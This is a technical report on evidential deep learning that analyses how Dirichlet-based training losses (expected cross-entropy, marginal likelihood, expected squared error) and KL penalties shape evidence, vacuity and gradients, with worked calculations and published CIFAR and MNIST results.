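# Evidential deep learning: what its Dirichlet training loss rewards, and how that relates to margin maximisation

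## What a Dirichlet over class probabilities adds to a classifier

Evidential deep learning is a method of training neural networks for classification, the task of assigning an input such as an image to one of K classes. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, whereas an evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over all possible lists of class probabilities. A user can read from it both a prediction and an indication of how much support the prediction has. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir gave the method its name and basic form in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018).

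Much of the appeal of an evidential classifier is that it estimates uncertainty with less computation. Older techniques compare many predictions for the same input, either from an ensemble of separately trained networks or from one network with random units switched off on each pass (Monte Carlo dropout). An evidential classifier needs only one network and one pass, an advantage that the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) stresses.

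### What one probability vector leaves out

For each class k an ordinary network computes a raw score z_k, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and training minimises the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the true class. Only the differences between logits affect the result. With two classes, logits of (0, 0) and of (5, 5) both give one half each, so the softmax discards whatever the overall height of the logits might have indicated.

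Ulmer and colleagues describe a two-class problem in which the training examples form two overlapping clusters. A network can output the same probabilities, one half for each class, at two different kinds of point. If the point lies where the clusters overlap, the training data there contain both labels in similar numbers, so one half is a well-informed estimate. If it lies far from both clusters, one half reflects no information. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) had already raised this objection to methods that flag unfamiliar inputs by the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *Evidential Machine Learning* (Denœux, 2026) draws the same contrast for medical scans, between a spot that is intrinsically ambiguous and a case unlike anything in the training set. Collecting examples from the unfamiliar region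 would help classify the distant point, while more data from the overlap would only confirm that both classes are about equally likely there.

The uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric. More data does not remove it, because the labels themselves vary, as the results of tossing a fair coin do. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to formalise the distinction. Researchers do not always use these terms in the same way. Malinin and Gales at first used "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights and "distributional" for uncertainty about inputs from a new source, but a year later, in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), they used the two words as synonyms.

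Researchers also dispute whether the definition is coherent, since it combines lack of knowledge with reducibility by data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden binary fact determines the label. A single observation of another kind would reveal that fact, but no amount of data from the deployment distribution would, so the uncertainty is plainly not aleatoric and yet more of the usual data does not reduce it. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", finds disagreement even about how much epistemic uncertainty a learner has. A learner that has ruled out all but two conflicting models has high epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between models, and almost none if it means the number of models that remain.

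### Mean and strength

A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has K positive parameters, α_1 to α_K. It gives each probability vector p a density proportional to

p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1).

The probability p_k of class k has mean m_k = α_k/S, where S is the sum of all the α_k. S is the Dirichlet strength, which many papers call the precision and write as α_0. The variance of p_k is m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1), so for a fixed mean the distribution narrows as S grows.

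With three classes, the Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give every class a mean probability of one third, and a softmax output could convey only that mean. Under (1, 1, 1) the density is flat, so a vector that puts nearly everything on one class is as likely as an even split. Under (100, 100, 100) almost all the density is close to the even split. The standard deviation of each class's probability is 0.24 in the first case and 0.027 in the second (own calculation). Malinin and Gales wanted a network to produce a sharp peak at the centre for an input known to be ambiguous, a flat density for an unfamiliar input, and a sharp peak in one corner for a confident prediction.

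Entropy gives another way to separate the two cases. The entropy of the mean vector, which measures total uncertainty, is 1.10 nats for both. Subtracting the average entropy of the vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, which measures the aleatoric part, leaves the mutual information between the label and the probability vector. This is one of the measures Malinin and Gales propose for distributional uncertainty. It is 0.27 nats for (1, 1, 1) and 0.003 for (100, 100, 100) (own calculation).

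The parameters can be read as counts. To learn the probabilities of a three-sided die, we can start from the flat distribution (1, 1, 1) and use Bayes' rule, which adds one to α_k each time side k comes up. After each side has come up 99 times, the result is (100, 100, 100), so the strength records how much data there has been. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) points out that a classifier has a harder task because every input has its own class probabilities. A training image usually has one label and a new image has none, so the network has to predict counts that nobody has made, which is why they are called pseudo-counts.

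Ordinary cross-entropy training does not determine the Dirichlet's strength, the sum of the α_k. If α_k = exp(z_k), the Dirichlet mean is exactly the softmax output, so a standard classifier can be viewed as predicting a Dirichlet mean, as Malinin and Gales note. But multiplying every α_k by ten changes neither the mean nor the cross-entropy. A network needs a different loss to learn a meaningful strength.

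### Evidence, belief mass and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues left the body of the network as it was and replaced the softmax with a function whose output is never negative. They used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The resulting number e_k is the evidence for class k, and the Dirichlet parameter is α_k = e_k + 1. A network that outputs no evidence for any class therefore gives the flat distribution. From the evidence they define a belief mass for each class and one further quantity for the whole prediction:

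b_k = e_k/S and u = K/S.

Since S equals the total evidence plus K, the belief masses and u always add up to one. u is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues call u the uncertainty and treat it as epistemic; later work calls it vacuity. The definition alone does not establish that a trained network's evidence supports the epistemic interpretation.

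The vocabulary comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which one may assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Belief assigned to the set of all classes amounts to "I do not know". Subjective logic, a formal system that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, connects such assignments to Dirichlet distributions. In the account that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, give of it, an opinion consists of the belief masses, the uncertainty mass u and a base rate a_k for each class, which is the probability one would assign without evidence. Each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet, with parameters

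α_k = b_k W/u + a_k W,

where W is a positive weight for the prior. Setting W = K and every base rate to 1/K recovers the rule α_k = e_k + 1 (own calculation). Subjective logic also defines a projected probability, b_k + a_k u, which shares the uncommitted mass out by base rate. With the same settings it equals the Dirichlet mean.

Sensoy and colleagues work through an example with ten classes. Before any evidence, the belief masses are all zero, all ten Dirichlet parameters are 1, and the vacuity u is 1. If the belief in one class is then 0.8 and the belief in each of the others is zero, u is 0.2 and the parameters sum to S = 10/0.2 = 50. The evidence for the favoured class is 50 × 0.8 = 40, so the Dirichlet is (41, 1, …, 1). Its mean gives that class a probability of 41/50, or 0.82, which is slightly more than the belief of 0.8 because the class also receives a tenth of the vacuity.

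Two variations on the example show how vacuity behaves (own calculations). If the same 40 units are spread evenly, four to a class, the Dirichlet becomes (5, …, 5) and the prediction is a ten-way tie, but S is still 50 and vacuity is still 0.2. Vacuity depends on the amount of evidence and does not measure conflict within it, for which Gao and colleagues describe a separate measure, dissonance. If all 40 units stay on one class but the number of classes changes, vacuity is 2/42, about 0.05, with two classes and 1000/1040, about 0.96, with a thousand. The same vacuity on two datasets can therefore reflect different amounts of evidence.

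How much evidence a network outputs for a given image depends on the training loss. Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses, including expected cross-entropy, and chose an expected squared error.

### Early demonstrations

The 2018 paper opens with an experiment that became a well-known illustration of the method. Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then rotated an image of the digit 1 through 180 degrees. The training had not prepared the network for rotated digits. The softmax version classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each time. This is worse than a tie between classes, because the output gave no sign of a problem. In the evidential version, the class probabilities dropped sharply and u rose after about 50 degrees. The experiment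 matters mainly to the history of the idea. It is weak evidence for the method because it covers only one digit, one kind of distortion and one small network.

In a similar illustration, Ulmer and colleagues used petal measurements from three iris species to compare an evidential network with an ensemble of 50 networks and with 50 dropout predictions. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the evidential network placed its density between those two. For a point far from all three clusters, its density was almost uniform, whereas the ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species. The comparison uses only two input dimensions and three test points, so it illustrates the intended behaviour but doesn't show how often it occurs. Ulmer and colleagues warn that the usual training method does not reward a network for producing the ideal density shapes.

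### Prior and posterior networks

Two related families of methods also output Dirichlets. Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced, train on both ordinary inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a source other than the one that produced the training data. The loss pulls the output towards a sharp Dirichlet on the correct class for ordinary inputs and towards the flat Dirichlet for OOD inputs. Charpentier and colleagues object that OOD examples are often unavailable and that no finite set can represent everything a network has not seen. Prior networks also have no limit on the total evidence they may give to inputs unlike either set. Charpentier and colleagues' alternative, the posterior network, maps each input to a point in a low-dimensional space and estimates the density of each class's training data there. It multiplies that density by the number of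 training examples in the class to get the evidence, then adds the evidence to a flat prior of ones. Because a density must integrate to one, a large amount of evidence near the training data leaves little for regions far away. An image that could be a 0 or a 6 should thus receive plenty of evidence for both, and an image of no digit almost none. The 2018 evidential method uses no OOD examples and does not limit the total evidence. Both surveys nevertheless class it with the posterior networks, on the grounds that its outputs update a uniform prior.

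The word "evidential" also applies to Denœux's networks, which don't use a Dirichlet. They compute evidence from an input's distance to learned prototypes and combine it by Dempster's rule.

### How researchers score uncertainty

OOD detection means using an uncertainty score to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Rejection, or selective classification, means withholding predictions whose uncertainty is too high. When Sensoy and colleagues gradually lowered the permitted uncertainty, the accuracy of the remaining predictions rose to 100%. Misclassification detection, a related task, means testing whether the score is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones.

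Detection results usually consist of two numbers, AUROC and AUPR, that do not depend on any one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the detector flags.

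AUPR needs more care, because a random detector's AUPR equals the fraction of positives in the test set. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) therefore reports the random detector's AUPR beside each result. AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive, as *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) explains. Malinin and Gales treat OOD inputs as positive, while Charpentier and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive.

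Malinin and Gales's results for misclassification detection show how misleading AUPR can be when error rates differ. An ordinary network, scored by its highest class probability, had a higher AUROC on MNIST (98.0%) than on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (92.4%). Its AUPR was lower on MNIST (26.6%) than on CIFAR-10 (48.7%), because the network misclassified only 0.4% of the digits but 8.0% of the photographs, making errors twenty times as common among the photographs. Different error rates can also mislead when two models are compared on the same data. On MNIST, the prior network's AUPR was 43.6%, well above the ordinary network's, but its error rate was also higher, at 0.6%. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that AUPR can rise because detection is better or simply because there are more errors to detect. Here AUROC also rose, to 99.0%, which suggests that detection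 did improve.

In an experiment from the same paper, with clean MNIST digits and OMNIGLOT characters as the OOD inputs, plain entropy separated the two sets almost perfectly, so the more elaborate scores had nothing to improve on. Malinin and Gales then added strong random noise to the images in training and testing, which made the digits hard to tell apart. The ordinary network's AUROC by entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The prior network's AUROC stayed at 99.8% with the differential entropy of its Dirichlet, which measures how spread out the density is. With mutual information, computed from the same Dirichlets, it was 22.3%, so familiar digits usually scored as more uncertain than the OMNIGLOT characters. The Dirichlet did carry extra information, but using it depended on the choice of score and on training the network with OOD examples.

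## What the expected cross-entropy loss rewards

Sensoy and colleagues train without out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, so the amount of evidence has to come from the labelled training data and the loss. Each of the three losses they considered scores a predicted Dirichlet against one observed label. All three favour a high mean probability for the true class, but they depend on the Dirichlet strength in different ways.

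### Three losses for one label

Let y be the true class. The marginal likelihood loss treats the Dirichlet as a prior over probability vectors and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that this prior gives to the label. That probability is the mean, α_y/S, so the loss is

log S − log α_y.

This is ordinary cross-entropy, applied to the Dirichlet mean. Expected cross-entropy takes the logarithm before averaging. It computes −log p_y for every possible probability vector p and averages the results over the Dirichlet, which gives

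ψ(S) − ψ(α_y).

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Expected squared error averages the squared distance between p and the vector that has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. With m_j for the mean probability of class j, and t_j equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, it is

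Σ_j (t_j − m_j)² + Σ_j m_j(1 − m_j)/(S + 1).

The first sum is the error of the mean and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet.

The digamma formula follows from the constant that makes the Dirichlet density integrate to one:

B(α) = ∫ p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1) dp = Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)/Γ(S).

Differentiating the integral with respect to α_y multiplies the integrand by log p_y. Dividing the result by B(α) gives the average of log p_y under the Dirichlet, so that average equals the derivative of log B(α). Since log B(α) is the sum of the log Γ(α_k) minus log Γ(S), and S increases at the same rate as α_y, the derivative is ψ(α_y) − ψ(S). The loss is the negative of this, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y). When the parameters are whole numbers, it equals 1/α_y + 1/(α_y + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1).

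If there are three classes and class 1 is the true one, the Dirichlets (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) both give class 1 a mean probability of one half, so the marginal likelihood loss is log 2, or 0.693, for each. Expected cross-entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833 for the first and 0.706 for the second. Expected squared error also differs, at 0.500 and 0.390 (own calculations).

The wider Dirichlet has a higher expected loss because it includes probability vectors that give the true class almost no probability. For those vectors −log p_y is very large, and the vectors that give the true class more probability than the mean don't lower the loss enough to offset this. Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann (2019), in *Uncertainty on Asynchronous Time Event Prediction*, state that in general, by Jensen's inequality, expected cross-entropy is never lower than ordinary cross-entropy at the mean. They used the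 loss to predict the next event in a sequence and called it the uncertainty cross-entropy, hence the abbreviation UCE. They argue that a low value guarantees a low ordinary cross-entropy, and that the loss also takes the spread of the class probabilities into account.

The loss rewards concentration even when the prediction is wrong. For any fixed mean, expected cross-entropy falls as S grows, because t × ψ′(t) decreases in t, where ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. If the true class has a mean of only 0.1, the loss is 2.829 with Dirichlet parameters (1, 9) and 2.348 with (10, 90) (own calculations). Moving evidence to the true class would lower the loss further, but if the network can't tell which class that is, a more concentrated wrong prediction still gives a lower loss than a less concentrated one with the same mean.

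### Why more evidence always lowers the loss

The consequence is clearest for an ambiguous input. Suppose 60% of the training examples at some input belong to class 1 and 40% to class 2, and the network cannot tell them apart. It must output one Dirichlet for all of them, so training minimises the average loss over both labels. The table gives that average for three Dirichlets whose mean matches these proportions exactly (own calculations).

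| Dirichlet | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 0.673 | 0.726 | 0.524 |
| (60, 40) | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.485 |
| (600, 400) | 0.673 | 0.674 | 0.480 |

The entropy of the labels is 0.673, and no prediction can bring the average cross-entropy below it. The marginal likelihood loss equals this minimum for any Dirichlet whose parameters are in the ratio 3 to 2, so it does not determine the strength. Expected cross-entropy approaches the minimum only as the evidence grows without limit. For large S and a correct mean, the excess is about (K − 1)/(2S), which follows from the approximation ψ(t) ≈ log t − 1/(2t) (own calculation).

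Without an additional term, expected cross-entropy has no finite optimum, because multiplying all the parameters of any finite Dirichlet by the same factor above one keeps the mean and lowers the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy also has no finite optimum when the label is certain, since a larger gap between the logits always lowers the loss. On the 60/40 input, however, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at a logit difference of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Expected cross-entropy also has a best mean on that input, but at that mean the loss keeps falling as the Dirichlet's strength increases.

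This is hard to reconcile with reading the Dirichlet parameters as counts. After six labels of class 1 and four of class 2, Bayes' rule updates the flat distribution (1, 1) to (7, 5). But the average expected cross-entropy on those ten labels is lower at (600, 400) than at (7, 5), 0.674 compared with 0.717 (own calculations). Ten thousand labels in the same proportion would give the same two averages. At a single input, the strength that minimises the loss does not depend on the amount of data.

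Sensoy and colleagues report that both the marginal likelihood loss and expected cross-entropy produced "excessively high belief masses" and less stable performance than expected squared error, which they therefore chose. They left the explanation to future work. Tsiligkaridis (2019), in *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attributes the excess to both losses training the network to maximise the likelihood of the correct class. This explanation fits inputs with clear labels, but not the ambiguous input, where expected cross-entropy still falls as evidence is added even though the mean is already correct.

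Even a loss that depends only on the Dirichlet mean, such as the marginal likelihood loss, rewards more evidence when the label is predictable, because α_k = e_k + 1. Every wrong class keeps a parameter of at least 1, so the mean of the true class cannot exceed 1 − (K − 1)/S. With ten classes, a mean of 0.99 requires a strength S of at least 900, and a mean of 0.999 requires at least 9,000 (own calculations).

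Expected squared error has the same tendency in a weaker form. Sensoy and colleagues write that it shrinks the variance by increasing evidence only when the evidence improves the fit to the data. This is not true in general, since the table shows that going from (6, 4) to (60, 40) lowers the squared error from 0.524 to 0.485 without changing the fit. However, the reward for more evidence fades faster than it does under expected cross-entropy. With ten classes and all the evidence on the true one, raising that evidence from 400 to 4,000 lowers expected cross-entropy by 0.020 and expected squared error by 0.0006, about thirty times less (own calculations). This is a plausible reason for the milder belief masses that Sensoy and colleagues saw, although they did not test it.

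A trained network always outputs finite evidence. Training stops after a set number of passes over the data, weight decay keeps the weights small, and the network cannot set the evidence for each input separately because all inputs share its weights. The loss alone does not determine the level of evidence, so it depends on these factors and on any penalty on evidence that the designer adds.

### The gradient on each logit

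Training changes the network through the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The form of this gradient depends on the evidence function, which turns the logit z_k into evidence e_k. With an exponential evidence function, e_k = exp(z_k) and α_k = exp(z_k) + 1, so a small increase in z_k raises α_k at the rate e_k. The chain rule then gives, for the expected cross-entropy L,

∂L/∂z_k = e_k ψ′(S) for each wrong class k,

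∂L/∂z_y = −e_y [ψ′(α_y) − ψ′(S)] for the true class.

The trigamma function ψ′ is positive and decreasing, and ψ′(t) is close to 1/t for large t. Since α_y is smaller than S, the bracket is positive. Each step of gradient descent therefore raises the true class's logit and lowers all the others.

In a softmax network the gradient is p_k for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true one. These add up to zero because only differences between logits matter, but the gradients of expected cross-entropy need not add up to zero. For the 60/40 input at the Dirichlet (6, 4), their sum, averaged over the two labels, is −0.043, so raising both logits together lowers the loss. At (60, 40) the sum is −0.005 (own calculations). Training adjusts the overall height of the logits through this sum, which quickly approaches zero as evidence accumulates. In a softmax network, that overall height does not affect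 the output.

When evidence is plentiful, the two kinds of network receive nearly the same gradient. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, derive the gradients of all three losses and conclude that under expected cross-entropy the gradient on a wrong class vanishes once the evidence is very large. This holds for ReLU and for another common evidence function, softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), which is a smooth version of ReLU. It does not hold for exponential evidence, because the factor e_k grows as fast as ψ′(S) shrinks and their product tends to the mean α_k/S (own calculation).

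Suppose a two-class network is confidently wrong, with evidence of 10 for the true class and 90 for the other. If the evidence is the exponential of the logit, the loss gradients are −0.85 on the true class's logit and 0.89 on the other. A softmax network with the same logits would have gradients of −0.9 and 0.9. With ReLU, the same evidence gives only −0.085 and 0.010 (own calculations). ReLU evidence equals the logit, so removing the 90 units of mistaken evidence means lowering that logit by 90 with a very small gradient.

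### Why learning stops where evidence is near zero

ReLU has a more serious problem with negative logits. Its slope there is zero, so a class with a negative logit receives no gradient. If all the logits for a training example are negative, the network outputs no evidence, its prediction is the flat Dirichlet, and the example cannot change the network. Pandey and Yu call the set of such outputs the zero-evidence region. With 100 classes, the expected cross-entropy in this region is 5.18, a large loss, but the gradient is still zero (own calculation).

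Pandey and Yu state this as a theorem for all three losses and all three evidence functions. It holds exactly for ReLU. Softplus and the exponential function never output exactly zero, so with them the gradient only tends to zero as the logits go to minus infinity, but it can still be very small at finite logits. With ten classes and every logit at −5, the gradient on the true class's logit is about −0.010 with either function, compared with −0.9 for a softmax network with the same logits (own calculations).

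Zero evidence causes difficulty because it is the output that evidential learning prescribes for an input unlike anything seen so far. Early in training, many training examples fit this description, and the network would learn most from their labels. However, the theorem covers only the gradient from the example itself. Other examples change the shared weights and may bring an example with zero evidence back into a region where it affects training.

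Pandey and Yu saw no such rescue in a small experiment. They trained LeNet, without the dropout layers of the original setup, on four MNIST digits, using ReLU evidence and expected squared error. Training accuracy rose to 50% within a few iterations and stayed there for the rest of the 100 iterations they show. Two of the digits had fallen to zero total evidence. A softmax network of the same design soon classified all four correctly.

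Larger experiments show how much the choice of loss and evidence function matters. Pandey and Yu trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last column gives results for the exponential function combined with their remedy.

| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
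| Expected squared error | 31.49 | 15.74 | 42.95 | 75.73 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.62 | 74.44 | 76.23 | 76.35 |
| Marginal likelihood | 61.27 | 74.48 | 76.12 | 76.43 |

Under expected cross-entropy, accuracy is about eight points lower with ReLU than with the exponential function, and about two points lower with softplus. The collapse in the top row occurs under expected squared error, the loss that Sensoy and colleagues preferred after experiments with at most ten classes. Pandey and Yu attribute it to the fact that this loss can never exceed 2, however wrong the prediction. Its gradient also shrinks as the number of classes K grows. At the flat Dirichlet, the gradient with respect to the true class's evidence has a magnitude of roughly 2/K. With ten classes it is 0.19, against 1.54 for expected cross-entropy, and with 100 classes it is 0.020, against 1.63 (own calculations). With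 100 classes, the gradient that should move an example away from the flat Dirichlet is therefore about eighty times smaller than under expected cross-entropy, even before the slope of the evidence function reduces it further.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) repeated and extended the comparison in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. On CIFAR-100, without any penalty on evidence, ReLU networks trained with expected cross-entropy or the marginal likelihood loss had accuracy around 10 to 20 points below a softmax network's, and those trained with expected squared error were more than 30 points below. They also reported a wider set of results for the marginal likelihood loss, averaged over three runs. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.10% with ReLU, 98.20% with softplus and 98.83% with the exponential function. On CIFAR-100, ReLU reached only 55.50%, compared with 75.61% for softplus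 and 75.76% for the exponential. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ReLU reached 33.08%, softplus 90.25% and the exponential 90.01%.

ReLU did worst on CIFAR-10, scoring 19.50% with a standard deviation of 13 points, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. In the 2023 experiments, ReLU scored 41.43% on the same dataset, and the penalty on wrong-class evidence was a hundred times heavier for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100. Such a penalty drives outputs towards zero evidence, so these figures don't measure the effect of the evidence function alone.

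The evidence for preferring the exponential function to softplus is weaker than the case against ReLU. Pandey and Yu prove that the exponential function passes on a larger gradient when all logits are negative, but for a negative logit z its slope is larger only by the factor 1 + exp(z), which lies between 1 and 2 and is almost exactly 1 far inside the low-evidence region. The exponential function also does not dependably protect against that region. In another of their tests, with the marginal likelihood loss and a strong penalty on wrong-class evidence, 48,318 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had an average evidence of at most 0.01 per class under the exponential function, compared with 29,483 under softplus and all 50,000 under ReLU.

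Pandey and Yu's remedy is to add −(K/S) log e_y to the loss, treating the vacuity K/S as a constant when computing the gradient. With exponential evidence, log e_y is the logit z_y, so the term raises the true class's logit with a gradient of magnitude K/S, which is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the penalty test, it left only 30 images at or below the 0.01 mark. Pandey and colleagues later wrote the term directly in logits, so that it would also work with other evidence functions, and switched it off once the true class's logit is positive.

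In the accuracy table, this remedy adds 33 points under expected squared error but only 0.12 points under expected cross-entropy, where the exponential function already avoids most of the problem.

### How close the loss is to ordinary cross-entropy

Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, ask whether training needs the average over the Dirichlet at all. Their alternative, a plug-in loss, evaluates an ordinary loss at the Dirichlet mean. For cross-entropy the plug-in loss is log S − log α_y, the same formula as the marginal likelihood loss. The exact difference between expected cross-entropy and the plug-in loss is

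[log α_y − ψ(α_y)] − [log S − ψ(S)].

The expected cross-entropy, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), differs from the cross-entropy of the mean probabilities, log S − log α_y, by at most 1/α_y + 1/S, because log t and ψ(t) differ by at most 1/t. If the mean probability of the true class stays above some fixed δ > 0, α_y is at least δS and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/S. With class 1 true, the difference is 0.140 for Dirichlet parameters (2, 1, 1) and 0.013 for (20, 10, 10) (own calculations). Hayta and colleagues prove a similar bound for smooth losses such as squared error, without the condition on δ.

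Cross-entropy needs that condition because the model can be confidently wrong. If the true class has no evidence, α_y stays at 1 while S grows, and the difference approaches 0.577 instead of zero. With Dirichlet parameters (1, 999) and class 1 true, the expected cross-entropy is 7.48 and the plug-in loss is 6.91 (own calculations). Even here the two losses are similar in size, so they are nearly interchangeable as measures of how well the mean fits the labels.

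The standard softmax classifier is a special case. Its output is the mean of a Dirichlet with α_k = exp(z_k), and its plug-in loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Hayta and colleagues note that K/S can exceed 1 without the added 1 in α_k, so they treat it as a measure of concentration, not as vacuity in the subjective-logic sense.

The plug-in loss leaves a softmax network's strength undetermined because it omits the small part of expected cross-entropy that rewards strength at a fixed mean. Training with expected cross-entropy is therefore nearly the same as training an ordinary classifier, but adds a weak and fading incentive for the network to raise its evidence.

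Hayta and colleagues tested how much that incentive contributes on Google Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of 30 spoken words. They trained two models with the same softplus evidence function and no penalty on evidence, one using expected cross-entropy and the other using the plug-in loss. Over five runs, the accuracies were almost equal, at 96.68% and 96.84%. The models differed when the researchers used vacuity to choose which predictions to withhold. With the threshold set so that 99.9% of the accepted predictions were right, the plug-in model accepted and correctly classified 83.55% of all recordings, and the model trained with expected cross-entropy only 47.14%. This gap is larger than the variation between runs, which was itself large, with two standard deviations of 6.58 and 15.60 points. When they used entropy of the mean instead of vacuity, the figures were 83.55%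 and 75.58%.

Hayta and colleagues say the plug-in models closely track the classical ones, but for cross-entropy the classical model in that comparison was trained with a penalty on evidence. Without the penalty, expected cross-entropy's direct reward for strength made vacuity a worse guide to errors. This is probably partly because the plug-in loss gives little reward for evidence that doesn't raise the mean of the predicted class. If nearly all the evidence goes to one class, vacuity and entropy rank the predictions identically, and in the plug-in model the two scores gave almost the same results at every threshold. Expected cross-entropy also rewards evidence that leaves the mean unchanged, which lowers vacuity without making the prediction any more likely to be right. The experiment covers one dataset and only familiar kinds of recording, so it does not show how the two losses compare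 on OOD inputs.

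## What the regularising term changes

Expected cross-entropy has no finite optimum, so designers usually add a penalty on evidence to the loss, most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the flat Dirichlet, whose parameters all equal 1. The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution r is the average of log(q/r) under q, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Some designs leave the true class out of the penalty, so the evidence for that class can still grow without limit. Others penalise the whole Dirichlet, which gives the loss a finite optimum, and the weight of the penalty then determines how much evidence a well-fitted input receives.

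### The 2018 penalty on the wrong classes

Sensoy and colleagues added their penalty because classes share visual patterns. A large circle in an MNIST image is evidence for a 0, but some sixes contain the same circle. If those sixes are rare, giving the circle less weight would raise the total loss, so the network keeps assigning them some evidence for 0. They wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any example the network cannot classify correctly.

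The penalty is computed by setting the true class's parameter to 1, leaving the others unchanged, and taking the KL divergence of the resulting Dirichlet from the flat one. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs (passes over the training data). This gradual increase keeps the network from settling on the flat Dirichlet for difficult examples before it has had time to learn them.

The penalty does not contain α_y, so it has no gradient with respect to the true class's evidence. When an image's label is certain, the combined loss is lowest with no evidence for the wrong classes and unlimited evidence for the true class.

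The penalty also does more than Sensoy and colleagues intended. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) point out in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* that it applies to every training example, including those the network classifies correctly. They argue that some evidence for a wrong class is often reasonable, because a badly written 3 looks like an 8 and some cats look like dogs.

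On an ambiguous input, the penalty acts on the evidence for every plausible class. In the earlier example, where 60% of the labels are class 1 and 40% are class 2, it penalises class 2's evidence when the label is 1 and class 1's evidence when the label is 2. With expected cross-entropy and a penalty weight of 1, the average loss is lowest near the Dirichlet (1.57, 1.18), which has only 0.75 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.73 (own calculation). If the label never varied, the optimum would have unlimited evidence and zero vacuity. At the optimum, vacuity under the 2018 penalty therefore depends on how much the labels vary (aleatoric uncertainty), not on how much data the network has seen.

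### A penalty on the whole Dirichlet

The alternative is to leave α_y in place and penalise the divergence of the full output from the flat Dirichlet. Because the flat Dirichlet has constant density, this divergence equals a constant minus the output's differential entropy, so adding λ times the divergence to the loss gives the same optimum as subtracting λ times the entropy.

Let η_k be the true probability of label k at a given input. The average loss there is

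Σ_k η_k [ψ(S) − ψ(α_k)] + λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

Write q for the density of Dir(α). The first term is the average of −Σ_k η_k log p_k under q, and the divergence is the average of log q(p) plus a constant. Taking out the factor λ, the loss becomes

λ × the average under q of [log q(p) − Σ_k (η_k/λ) log p_k] + constant.

The sum inside the bracket is, up to a constant, the log density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The loss therefore equals λ times the KL divergence of q from that Dirichlet, plus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so the only optimum is

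α_k = 1 + η_k/λ.

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for a single observed label, which this report extends to label probabilities. In the single-label case, the loss adds 1/λ to the parameter of the observed class, whereas Bayes' rule would add 1. The loss therefore treats each label as if it were 1/λ identical observations.

The η_k add up to one, so for every input the total evidence at the optimum is 1/λ and the vacuity is K/(K + 1/λ). Ambiguity affects only how the evidence is divided among the classes. The table gives the optimum for ten classes (own calculations).

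| Penalty weight λ | Total evidence | Vacuity | Mean probability of a class whose label is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

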